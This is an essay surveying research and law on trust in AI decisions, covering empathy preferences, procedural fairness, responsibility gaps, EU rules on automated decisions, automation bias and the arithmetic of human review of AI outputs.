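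In three studies reported in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026), participants imagined events such as a father's death and picked a reply from one of two truthfully labelled decks, "human" or "AI". They chose the human deck in 57%, 58% and 62% of trials, but rated the AI replies higher. The difference was between 0.8 and 0.9 points out of 7 in the first two studies and about 0.2 points in the third, which used selected human replies, including some by trained crisis responders. In a fourth study, people who asked for replies about their own lives also chose human replies more often but rated AI replies higher.

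Participants apparently wanted something from a human reply that the ratings didn't capture, though they still chose AI about four times in ten. One possibility is that they valued the effort a person had put into the reply. In the second study, the more effort participants thought had gone into a reply, the more heard they felt, and the link was stronger for human replies. But they also thought the AI had made more effort than the humans. A chatbot can write a long, thoughtful message in seconds, so length and thoughtfulness are no longer reliable signs of a person's effort.

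### Having a say when the decision goes against you

Procedural justice is the fairness of how someone reaches a decision, rather than of the result. The psychologists Allan Lind and Tom Tyler helped establish its importance. In this research, people who lose a case are more likely to accept the decision if they had a chance to speak, felt that the decision-maker treated them with respect and received a reason. A patient who is refused an expensive drug may take it better if a doctor has listened to her and explained the refusal.

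Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, review two explanations for why people value having a voice. People may hope to influence the result. They may also value being allowed to speak because it recognises them as members of the community whose views count, which can matter even when their words have little effect. But they have to feel that someone has listened. One study in the review found that speaking up made a process seem less fair to people who had little chance of influencing it.

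A hearing can improve a decision or merely make people accept it. If a hospital's panel listens to patients and sometimes changes its mind, their trust has a better basis, because the panel can learn from them. A panel that listens politely may still win their cooperation, at least until they notice that it never changes anything. A patient could check by asking how often the panel has changed a plan after hearing from someone like her.

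Chen and colleagues tested whether a hearing helps when the judge is a machine. In 2020 they gave each of 1,710 Americans one story about a man who lost a claim for a refund on a $2,500 camera, was denied bail, or received the maximum sentence for manslaughter. Each story described the judge, either a human or an algorithm, as highly competent. Some versions gave the man a hearing. With the algorithm, this meant speaking to a computer that transcribed his words and assessed his credibility and emotions. In some versions, people could also trace how each factor had affected the decision.

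On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the algorithm's procedure 0.47 points less fair than the human judge's. A hearing raised fairness ratings by 0.30 points, and a traceable decision raised them by 0.31. If these effects simply add, an algorithmic procedure with a hearing would be rated 0.17 points less fair than a human judge's without one, which closes almost two thirds of the gap. If the algorithm's decision were also traceable and the human's were not, the algorithm's procedure would be rated about 0.14 points fairer. But a hearing made human judges seem fairer too, so the algorithm compares best with a human judge who would not have held one.

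The gap also didn't vary reliably between the camera, the bail decision and the prison sentence, although the last could add ten years to John's time in prison. Chen and colleagues asked participants how accurate and thorough the judge was, whether it understood John and whether he had a good chance to speak. Beliefs about accuracy and thoroughness seemed to explain more of the gap than beliefs about whether John was heard and understood. If that is right, good evidence of a machine's accuracy might do more to make it seem fair than a sympathetic manner would. However, this analysis was exploratory, and participants only read about a hearing, so someone who has to plead with a computer for his freedom may feel differently.

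### Whether imitation will do

If people value a hearing before a machine, perhaps designers could also imitate the rest of human contact. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes on Engagement*, released in December 2025, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues tested whether such imitation increases trust. Anthropomorphism means attributing human characteristics to something that isn't human.

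Researchers first asked 1,100 people in ten countries what made a chatbot seem human or not. About 32% mentioned the flow of the conversation, 24% how well the chatbot understood their point of view, and 23% the speed of its replies. Fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness, morality or a soul, although 75% rated the chatbot as conscious when asked directly.

The researchers then built four versions of a chatbot for 2,400 people in Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States. The most humanlike version had a human name and icon, wrote informally, varied its response times and asked warm follow-up questions. The least humanlike had a robot icon and answered promptly in a factual tone. The other two were humanlike in either design or warmth, but not both. All participants knew they were talking to an AI.

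People rated the most humanlike version 0.39 points more humanlike than the plainest, on a scale from 1 to 5, and they sent it more messages. But they didn't consider it more competent or intelligent. In a Trust Game with real stakes, they entrusted nearly the same number of points to each version. The pooled result hid differences between countries. Brazilians reported more trust in AI after using a humanlike version, while Japanese participants reported less after using a version with humanlike design but no extra warmth. These comparisons are tentative because each version had only about 100 users per country.

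The Trust Game result is surprising because the meta-analysis found that resemblance to a human being predicted trust in AI. It may be due partly to the game, since a chatbot has no use for the points, and partly to the conversations, which covered everyday topics such as food. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues warn that people might respond differently if they were seeking medical advice or hearing a voice instead of reading text.

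Imitation seems to work better for comfort. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* describes research in which people benefited emotionally from a 25-minute conversation about their feelings, whether they believed they were talking to a person or to AI. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026) finds that people like AI's sympathetic replies, although these tend to follow a template. Such a reply can give a patient real comfort, but if the program would send much the same words to anyone in distress, they don't show that it has taken account of anything particular to her.

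A program can change its recommendation in response to what a patient tells it. If it drops a drug that would numb a violinist's fingers, her information has had the effect she wanted, whether or not the program "listened" to her. It is harder for a program to share her stake in the outcome, because even if it writes "we're in this together," it has nothing to lose if she dies. *Calibrating trust in generative artificial intelligence for clinical communication* recommends that such systems acknowledge distress without posing as clinicians with feelings, and that patients still be able to identify a responsible professional.

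### Swindlers are good at contact too

People are bad at telling from someone's manner whether to trust them, and cheats know how to seem sincere. A patient who trusts her surgeon because he looked her in the eye may therefore be no better off than one who trusts a program because it sounds friendly. She may be worse off if his manner makes her overlook his results.

Good evidence supports this objection. Everett and colleagues report that people judge others' competence and morality from minimal cues, often automatically, and that irrelevant features such as attractiveness can mislead them. Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo's 2006 review, *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, found that people correctly told truth from lies about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In writing, people may not even know whether there is a person to judge. Festor and colleagues used the 50 most convincing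 GPT-4 texts, which earlier readers had rated 4.4 on average on a scale where 5 meant "definitely human-written". Selecting the texts this way raised the average, but a swindler would also choose the most convincing ones.

Conversation can, however, help people judge whom to trust. In *The evolution of one-shot cooperation* (1993), Robert Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan let strangers talk for half an hour before a game in which each could cheat the others. Players then predicted who would cheat them, and did better than chance. People also don't automatically trust a pleasant manner. In the six-country experiment, users sent more messages to the most humanlike chatbot than to the plainest one but didn't entrust more points to it.

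People learn much more from contact when they can see how the other person behaves over time. Players in the 50-round Trust Game adjusted their investments to how trustworthy their partners proved to be. The man whose GP has supported him through 15 years of illness has seen her admit mistakes, return calls and change her mind, and a swindler would find that hard to keep up. This gives him a good reason to trust her that he couldn't have had at their first meeting.

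Many serious decisions don't allow for that kind of acquaintance. A patient who meets her surgeon on the morning of the operation can learn little about his character in ten minutes, however kind he seems. But she can use the time to tell him that she once had a reaction to an anaesthetic, which isn't in her notes.

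## The argument that a person must answer for the decision

If the surgeon forgets his patient's warning about the anaesthetic and she wakes up in intensive care, she can ask him why it happened, blame him and claim compensation from the hospital. If a program had ignored the same warning, she might not know whom to ask. Some people want a human involved in serious decisions because of cases like this. They may accept that the program makes fewer mistakes, but they want someone to answer for the ones it makes.

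Their argument, which rests on answerability, runs as follows:

1. A grave decision about someone gives her a claim to reasons and, if it wrongs her, to blame someone and receive redress.
2. Only a being that understands this claim, and that others can hold to it, can meet it.
3. A machine is not such a being.
4. So a person must make the decision or take responsibility for it.

Even someone who thinks trust is just a forecast could accept this argument, because it doesn't depend on what trust is.

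### What a harmed person can claim

Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, takes answering for a decision to mean explaining what good one saw in acting as one did, beyond describing what caused the decision. An eyewitness can't do this on someone else's behalf. Kiener discusses the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who has done nothing wrong but kills a child through bad luck. He thinks the driver still owes the parents an answer, even if it is only that he did his best and the accident was beyond his control. Dismissing the death as bad luck that had nothing to do with him would disrespect them.

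Kiener acknowledges that most philosophers don't recognise this as genuine moral responsibility. But the first premise doesn't need such a strong view. A hospital that lets a program choose a patient's treatment has itself made a choice, and the patient can reasonably ask the hospital for its reasons whether or not the treatment fails. But she can reasonably blame someone only if they were at fault.

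The second premise is false for compensation, which requires only money and a rule for paying it. New Zealand compensates people injured by medical treatment without making them prove fault. The premise is more plausible for giving reasons. A program could list the facts that led it to choose a drug, perhaps more accurately than a doctor could describe her own thinking, but in Kiener's sense the list isn't an answer unless somebody is prepared to defend those facts as good reasons. It is most plausible for blame, since there is little point in blaming something that can't recognise that it did wrong.

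In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) examines whether a machine could take blame by considering what it would take to punish one. An army could dock a robot's wages, restrain it or destroy it. Sparrow argues that none of this would be punishment unless the robot suffered, in such a way that we would owe it compensation if it turned out to be innocent. But we would then have to care about such robots as we do about human soldiers, which would defeat the purpose of sending them to war in soldiers' place. He doubts that machines will ever be able to suffer in this way.

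### The responsibility gap

If machines can't answer for their decisions, people have to, but holding people responsible may be unfair. We normally do so only if they had enough control, which includes knowing the relevant facts and being free to choose differently. Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004) argues that machines that learn from experience can leave nobody with enough control.

Normally the operator is responsible for a machine that works as its manual describes, and the manufacturer for one that doesn't. But suppose a lift that learns from the traffic in its building leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, so he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since it was installed. Matthias calls this a responsibility gap.

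Matthias also describes a program that looks for lung cancer cells where no experienced pathologist is available. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer and accepted more false alarms in return. A healthy patient may therefore receive a frightening diagnosis even though the programmer did the best he could. Matthias dismisses the idea of having an expert check each result, because a clinic with an expert available wouldn't need the program. There may be nobody to blame for the false diagnosis, but the designers can still answer for it, because they expected false alarms and can explain why they preferred them to missed cancers.

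Sparrow applies similar reasoning to autonomous weapons. He imagines an AI-controlled aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons and are trying to surrender. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow thinks it would be unfair to charge the programmers if they had warned the army of the risk, or if the machine had learned to make choices they couldn't predict. He thinks it would also be unfair to charge the commander, who sent the aircraft but didn't choose its target, and that no one can punish the machine.

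He compares such weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them but understand too little to be responsible themselves. He concludes that it would be unethical to use weapons for which nobody can be held responsible, because the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who was responsible and why.

Sparrow accepts that officers are responsible when artillery shells land off target, because they took that risk when they fired. That reasoning seems to apply equally to an officer who sends out an autonomous weapon knowing how often it attacks the wrong people. It is harder to apply to an officer whose superiors assured him that the weapon wouldn't attack the wrong people.

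### Too many people to hold responsible

Kiener argues that AI creates too much responsibility, not too little. On his view, people are answerable for a harm if they helped cause it and had an obligation to guard against harms of that kind, even if they did nothing wrong. Suppose Carol designs software that makes a self-driving car speed up when the road is clear, but the software sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the car's owner, fits tyres that save fuel but grip less well in the wet. One foggy day the car speeds up, skids and crashes, which neither the software nor the tyres would have caused alone. Carol and Dan both owe the victims an answer, as do any testers, regulators and designers who contributed, and none of them can avoid giving one by pointing to the others.

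Perhaps nobody deserves blame for the crash, but harm without blame is not new. A careful surgeon can lose a patient without being at fault, and the family may still want to hear from the surgeon.

Kiener's view creates a practical problem, because victims can't question everyone and it would be unjust to single out a few people arbitrarily. He suggests someone could volunteer. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens propose that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept what they call "blank check" responsibility for an autonomous military robot's actions.

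A hospital's medical director could likewise volunteer to answer for a treatment program's decisions, and could refuse until she had seen good test results. Her consent would largely answer the objection that it is unfair to hold her responsible for choices she couldn't control. But a junior doctor who has to sign to keep her job hasn't really volunteered.

Danaher, in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, argues that some responsibility gaps are welcome. If two patients have an equal claim to the last intensive care bed, whoever chooses between them may feel guilty for years, and leaving the choice to a machine could spare people that guilt. This is a reasonable case for delegating a choice between equally defensible options, but not for leaving nobody answerable for a preventable mistake.

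### Answering for a decision without making it

An organisation can be liable for a decision that no human reviewed. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after a chatbot on its website misinformed him about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

Manufacturers can be liable too, even if they weren't negligent. The EU's 2024 product liability directive treats software as a product, and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Under it, someone injured by a program can claim against its maker, but must generally show that the program was defective and caused the injury.

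But a violinist can be compensated without learning why she lost the feeling in her fingers. The hospital's director can explain why the hospital uses the program, for example because its patients live longer, but may be unable to explain why the program chose this drug for her.

The argument for human involvement depends heavily on whether the director's explanation is enough. Doctors already justify some treatments by the procedure that selected them. If a clinical trial assigns drugs at random, nobody can give a patient a personal reason for the one she received, but she agreed to let chance decide. A patient whose hospital said it would choose a treatment to suit her can reasonably expect to learn how her circumstances affected the choice.

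### Blaming the nearest person

Insisting that a human be responsible can also produce a scapegoat. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the operator of an automated system can take the blame for its failures despite having had little control over it. The operator then protects the system, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Operators shut off emergency pumps that would have helped cool the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But a valve had jammed open, and the control room had no direct indicator of how much cooling water was left. The readings the operators had wrongly suggested there was too much. The plant's managers had also ignored repeated problems with the filters, one of which became clogged and set off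 the accident. Elish accepts that the operators made things worse, but objects to treating their actions in isolation.

In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while a safety driver was at the wheel. Investigators found that the driver had been looking at her phone, but they also criticised Uber's safety practices. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company, and the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

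A doctor who approves a program's choices could end up in a similar position. If she has two minutes per patient and can't tell how the program made its choice, the patient can complain about her, but she can't explain the decision. By Crootof and colleagues' standard, it would be unfair to hold her responsible, because she lacked the time and information to decide for herself. Sparrow raises the same worry about a fighter pilot who relies on AI to identify targets.

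### Trusting the people behind the machine

If people must answer for a program, a patient who says she trusts the program may really be trusting those people. Durán and Pozzi attribute this view to the philosopher Margit Sutrop, who holds that trust in AI is trust in its designers and developers. Al also thinks we should trust, and if necessary blame, the people who develop and use AI, because they can respond to trust and blame.

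In *On the Relationship Between Interpersonal Trust and Technological Reliability*, Caltagirone, Conover and colleagues locate trust in a wider network made up of everyone involved in creating an AI system or producing the information it uses.

This view is hardest to apply when a program does something its makers didn't foresee. A patient can't have trusted the makers to pick a particular drug for her if they didn't know which drug the program would pick. But she can trust them to test it on patients like her, disclose its limits, watch for mistakes and withdraw it if necessary. People trust drug companies this way, although no company can predict how every patient will react. Failing to foresee what a program does therefore doesn't by itself excuse its makers. The lift's manufacturer could have limited how long anyone waited, even though it couldn't predict where the lift would leave someone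 waiting.

Sparrow compares holding programmers responsible for an autonomous machine to holding parents responsible for children who have left their care. The comparison fits a company that has released its software for anyone to run and can no longer change or recall it. It fits less well when a company runs a program on its own computers and can see the program's mistakes and correct them the same day.

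### What European law requires

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people a right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When an organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their views and contest the decision. Decisions based on health data are more tightly restricted and generally require explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

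A cancer patient could therefore consent to let a program choose her treatment and still ask for a person to intervene afterwards. But an organisation might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the program chooses, so that the decision isn't "solely" automated.

The EU's Court of Justice limited a similar manoeuvre in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA produced credit scores, but banks made the lending decisions. The court ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, Article 22 might still apply to a treatment program when a doctor signs off on its recommendations, if she almost always follows them.

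A mobile phone company refused an Austrian woman a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check. In February 2025 the court ruled that people in her position are entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to assess their data, and that a complicated formula isn't enough. This is more than Simion and Kelp would require of a diagnostic program, though the case concerned credit, not medicine.

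The European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 in November 2025. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the changes would move Article 22 away from being a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's later article *The Digital Omnibus* reports that a compromise draft discussed by member states dropped the proposal. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reported in October 2026 that the member states had agreed their position on the wider package and would next negotiate a final text. The existing Article 22 remains in force.

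Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires systems that the Act classes as high-risk, which include many medical devices, to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, guard against relying on it too much, override its output and stop it. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

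The Act doesn't usually require a person to make or review each decision. For remote biometric identification, however, two people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The Act excludes systems used only for military purposes, so it doesn't cover Sparrow's aircraft.

The main high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, with another year for AI in products such as medical devices. The Commission proposed postponing the two dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that Parliament and the Council agreed on a timetable in May, and Digital Policy Alert records that Parliament adopted its first-reading position in June.

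### Whether people should have a right to a human decision

In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the legal scholar Aziz Huq argues against a general right to have a human make the decision. The paper is mainly about government decisions, such as who receives welfare or bail. Huq considers several justifications, including accuracy, people's interests in taking part and receiving reasons, and the worry that machines don't treat people as individuals. He concludes that none of them justifies a general right. He instead proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" that people could enforce in court.

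Huq's proposal suits someone whose main concern is a wrong or discriminatory result. A human judge may be less accurate than a program, give reasons other than his real ones, and judge people by the groups they belong to. If a bail program is better in all these ways, a right to a human decision could keep more people in jail who should be free. But a good program doesn't ensure that anyone will explain its decision or apologise for a mistake, so the people affected would also need a right to an answer from whoever uses it.

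According to the dignity-based case for a human decision, some decisions, however accurate, wrong a person if nobody has considered her as a person. Sparrow argues that someone must take responsibility for killing an enemy, because otherwise we treat the enemy "like vermin". He develops the point in a 2016 article, *Robots and Respect*. A reply from the same year, with the same main title, describes him as holding that autonomous weapons fail to convey respect for enemy combatants, or even convey disrespect. It answers that they are no different in this from weapons that armies already accept.

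The reply is partly right, since the crew of a bomber may never see the people they kill, and a human soldier may despise his enemy. Having a human on the staff is also not enough to ensure that someone is considered as a person. A judge who approves a program's sentences without reading the files shows the defendants no more respect than if the program had sentenced them alone.

The dignity argument is most persuasive for decisions to condemn or kill someone, and weaker for interpreting a medical scan. A cancer patient may care more about living longer than about having a human decide. If she can choose between the program and an oncologist, she can judge for herself how much a human decision matters to her, but the soldiers trying to surrender to Sparrow's aircraft cannot choose whether a human makes the decision.

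## Whether adding a human reviewer makes decisions safer

Over half of American adults told Gallup they would be comfortable with AI making medical decisions if a clinician could override them. But the clinician makes those decisions safer only if she can tell which ones are wrong. Human review had very different results in two well-known cases from before modern AI.

### A false alarm and a ship off course

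Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a siren went off at a Soviet command post near Moscow. Computers using satellite data indicated that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, had to decide whether to report an attack to his superiors. He recalled in the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013) that the system rated the alert's reliability as "highest". He reported a malfunction instead. Sunlight reflected off high clouds had triggered a false alarm.

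Petrov had evidence from outside the satellite system. Ground radar, which he considered more reliable, couldn't confirm a launch, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Russian who ‘saved the world’ recalls his decision as 50/50* (2015). This was weak evidence at first, because the radar detected missiles only well after launch. He also expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles, as Physics Today's *nuclear false alarm* explains. Even so, he put his chances of being right at 50-50.

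The Petrov case is weaker evidence than it seems that preventing a catastrophe requires a human check on machines, though people often cite it for this. Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired Russian general, told the Associated Press that Soviet leaders would have waited for radar confirmation anyway. Petrov himself thought that his colleagues, who had trained as soldiers to obey orders, would have passed the alarm on. If he was right, whether the alarm was passed on depended on which officer was on duty that night. One correct decision also can't show how often an officer like Petrov would have dismissed a warning of a real attack.

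On 10 June 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty, carrying 1,509 people from Bermuda to Boston, ran aground near Nantucket, about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1997), a letter from US accident investigators to the cruise line, explains that the cable to the ship's GPS antenna came loose 52 minutes after departure. The GPS receiver switched to estimating the ship's position from its speed and heading. The autopilot's makers hadn't programmed it to detect the switch, so it stopped correcting for wind and current, and the ship drifted off course for more than 33 hours.

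The Royal Majesty's officers plotted the ship's position every hour, but they took each position from the GPS, so they were only checking the GPS against itself, according to the NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997). The captain visited the bridge several times and looked at the same chart. When a buoy appeared on the radar about where the chief officer expected one, he assumed it marked the entrance to the shipping lanes, but it was probably the marker for a shoal about 17 miles west of there. The second officer never saw the next buoy but told the captain he had. He also did nothing when lookouts reported unexpected lights and, later, discoloured water ahead.

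Several people were reviewing the machine, but this gave little protection because they relied on the same faulty source. They had a second navigation system, Loran-C. The second officer knew it was accurate in that area but didn't use it to check the GPS. The NTSB blamed the officers' overreliance on automation, but also their training and the design of the equipment.

### Following a machine against the evidence

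Psychologists call the officers' mistake automation bias, which means following a machine's output, or its lack of a warning, despite available evidence to the contrary. A radiologist can make this mistake, for example, if she looks less carefully at a scan because the program hasn't marked anything on it.

Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, tested how far people would follow a machine in an apparent emergency. A robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot", secretly controlled by a researcher, led volunteers one at a time to a conference room. With some of them, it first went into the wrong room and circled twice. The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, the robot pointed them towards the back of the building, away from the marked exit they had come in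 through. All 26 people in the main experiment followed it, although half had just seen it perform badly.

The researchers tried more serious faults with other volunteers. An experimenter told some of them that the robot had broken down, and the robot directed others to a dark room blocked by furniture. Robinette told R&D World (*Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?*, 2016) that of the 42 volunteers in total, 37 followed the robot, two waited beside it and three left by the marked exit.

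These results are surprising because an earlier navigation experiment by Robinette found that people lost significant trust in a robot after a single failure. Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016) suggests that the robot became an authority figure under the time pressure of an emergency. But volunteers may also have assumed that a university wouldn't send them into danger, or that a rescue robot might know where the fire was even if it was bad at finding conference rooms.

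Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, studied a decision with graver imagined consequences. Participants saw eight images flash past, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to say whether it had shown enemies or civilians. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, and they could then change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. The researchers had reminded them that mistakes could kill children, and the robot had said it could be wrong.

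| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| Accuracy before hearing from the robot | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed their identification when it disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Accuracy after it disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

In the second experiment, people did worse than chance. Their first answers were right 65% of the time, so when the robot contradicted them at random, it was wrong about 65% of the time. If they had always given in, they would have been right only 35% of the time.

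Participants often changed their answers when the robot disagreed, even though they had committed to them before hearing the robot's. They were unsure of their answers, and those in the second experiment rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. Changing their minds was reasonable given that belief, but they were wrong to hold it without any evidence of the robot's accuracy. The robot's appearance made little difference, since even a machine that gave its verdict in a text box persuaded people in 65.1% of disagreements. However, the task was a memory test with no real victims, and Holbrook and colleagues say future studies should include soldiers, police officers and emergency medical staff.

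Wrong suggestions from a machine can sway experts too. In *Automation bias in mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists rated about 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right but only about 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were about 80% and 20%.

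People don't defer to machines about everything. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on military dilemmas, participants often doubted that a robot understood morality, and none mentioned following its advice blindly. But people may not notice or admit how much advice has influenced them. A reviewer who would question a machine's ethical advice may also still accept its reading of a blurred image.

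*Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* reports that people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors after the researchers took it away. Doctors whose hospital trains them using a program may therefore learn its errors and fail to catch them when reviewing its decisions.

### The arithmetic of reviewing

Even a reviewer who resists automation bias can make decisions worse, because she may also overturn correct ones. Suppose a program is right in 90 cases out of 100, and its reviewer corrects 40% of its errors (four cases) but overturns 5% of its correct answers (4.5 cases on average). Together they are right 89.5% of the time, slightly less often than the program alone. The reviewer may not realise this if she remembers the errors she corrected and never learns that she overturned correct answers.

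In general, let p be the program's accuracy, c the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and w the share of its correct answers that she wrongly overturns. Then:

Joint accuracy = p(1 − w) + (1 − p)c

The reviewer improves accuracy only if her corrections outnumber the correct answers she spoils:

(1 − p)c > pw, or equivalently c/w > p/(1 − p)

For a program that is right 90% of the time, p/(1 − p) is 9. The reviewer must therefore be more than nine times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to overturn a right one. The reviewer in the example is only eight times as likely, so she just misses the mark. The same reviewer would help a weaker program and harm a better one:

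| Program's accuracy | Errors corrected per 100 cases | Correct answers spoiled per 100 cases | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8 | 4 | 84% |
| 90% | 4 | 4.5 | 89.5% |
| 95% | 2 | 4.75 | 92.25% |
| 99% | 0.4 | 4.95 | 94.45% |

A hospital that replaces its program with a better one may therefore need to change what its reviewers do, because a reviewer who improved the old program's decisions could make the new program's decisions worse, even if they are as skilled as before.

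Accuracy and safety can also differ, because some errors do more harm than others. Suppose each error the reviewer corrects would have killed a patient, while each correct answer she overturns leads only to an unnecessary scan. She then saves four lives and causes four or five unnecessary scans, and most people would want her to continue even though she makes the final decisions less accurate. If she instead overturns good treatments because they look unusual, her mistakes could be as deadly as the program's.

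### When people and AI decide together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the most comprehensive evidence, combining 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people, AI and the two together performed the same task. On average, the combination did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone by 0.23 standard deviations.

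A hospital could use these results to argue for or against a human reviewer, depending on whether it now relies on doctors or on a program. Giving doctors a program will probably improve their decisions. But if the hospital already has a program that outperforms its doctors, letting the doctors make the final decision may lead to more deaths.

The average hides an important exception. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the combination fell short of the AI alone by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues describe experiments that used the same AI accuracy and the same design for different tasks:

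| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spot fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classify images of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

People who are good at a task may also be good at judging when to trust themselves over the AI. The people classifying birds could apparently tell which of the AI's answers to reject, while those reading hotel reviews often couldn't.

The type of task also mattered. Combinations of people and machines lost accuracy when people chose between fixed options, but seemed to do better when people created something, such as a text or an image. The gain on creative tasks could have been due to chance, but the difference between the two types of task was too large for that. Most high-stakes decisions, such as whether to operate or grant bail, resemble choices between fixed options.

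Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference when the AI explained its answers or when it stated how confident it was. In a newer review by Raees and Papangelis, which covers research up to 2025, attempts to help people accept good advice and reject bad advice worked in seven studies, backfired in five and had no clear effect in six.

These experiments may underestimate what a reviewer can do in practice. Someone who sorts bird pictures sees the same picture as the AI, whereas a doctor can also talk to her patient. But AI has improved a great deal since 2023, so it is probably now better than people at more tasks, and human involvement did harm in the experiments where the AI was better.

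### A reviewer who is less accurate than the machine

Medical diagnosis may already be such a task. Revell reported that Microsoft's diagnostic system was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a system gets 80 out of 100 diagnoses right, and the physician who reviews them would get 40 right on her own. Suppose also, for simplicity, that she is as likely to be right when the system is wrong as when it is right. She would then be right in 8 of the 20 cases the system got wrong, so she could in theory raise the score from 80 to 88. But she would also be wrong in 48 of the 80 cases it got right, so when only one of them was right, it would usually be the system. If she overruled the system every time they disagreed, the pair would score 40.

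A reviewer who is less accurate than the system can still help if she overrules it only when she has a particular reason to think it is wrong. Suppose she accepts its diagnosis in 95 of 100 cases and overrules it in the other five because she has noticed something the system had no information about, such as the patient taking somebody else's pills. If she corrects four errors and spoils one correct diagnosis, the number of correct diagnoses rises from 80 to 83, even though she would have been right less than half the time on her own. A reviewer's overall accuracy therefore matters less than whether she has information the system lacks, and whether she can accept its diagnosis when she has nothing to add.

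In simulated cases, a physician has little chance to use knowledge from outside the case file, because the file contains everything there is to find out. With a real patient, she might notice a frightened glance at a husband or the smell of alcohol. But physicians can easily overestimate how often such clues justify overruling a better diagnostician.

### Why a little control is so reassuring

People value being able to adjust a machine's output, even when they can change it very little. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst and colleagues let participants choose between their own forecasts and those of a more accurate algorithm. Participants were considerably more likely to choose the algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even when the adjustments had to be small. Allowing larger adjustments made little further difference.

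This result is useful to anyone who wants people to accept a good algorithm. If users may adjust its forecasts, but only by a few points, more of them will use it and they can't do much damage. However, the result is hard to apply to a decision such as whether to amputate a leg, where no small adjustment is possible. It also shows that people's comfort is a poor measure of safety, since a little control can reassure them without preventing any serious error.

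Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) studied how people judge a professional and an AI working together. They asked 166 people to imagine having an ultrasound scan for a blood clot and to watch a video of the procedure. In some versions an AI monitored the technician throughout, and in others the technician asked it to check the scan. The technician made either two errors or none, and the AI was always right. Participants rated how trustworthy the technician, the AI and the pair were, from 1 to 7.

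| What participants saw | Technician | AI | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI monitors, technician makes errors | 5.54 | 5.36 | 5.57 |
| AI monitors, no errors | 6.18 | 5.14 | 5.86 |
| Technician asks AI, makes errors | 5.19 | 5.11 | 5.30 |
| Technician asks AI, no errors | 5.37 | 4.67 | 5.11 |

People didn't rate the pair as much more trustworthy than its better member. When the technician made no errors, people trusted the pair less than the technician alone. The technician's errors reduced trust in the technician, even though the AI caught them and the scan always succeeded. The errors had no reliable effect on trust in the AI or the pair. Fewer than 30 people viewed each version, so small differences in the table mean little.

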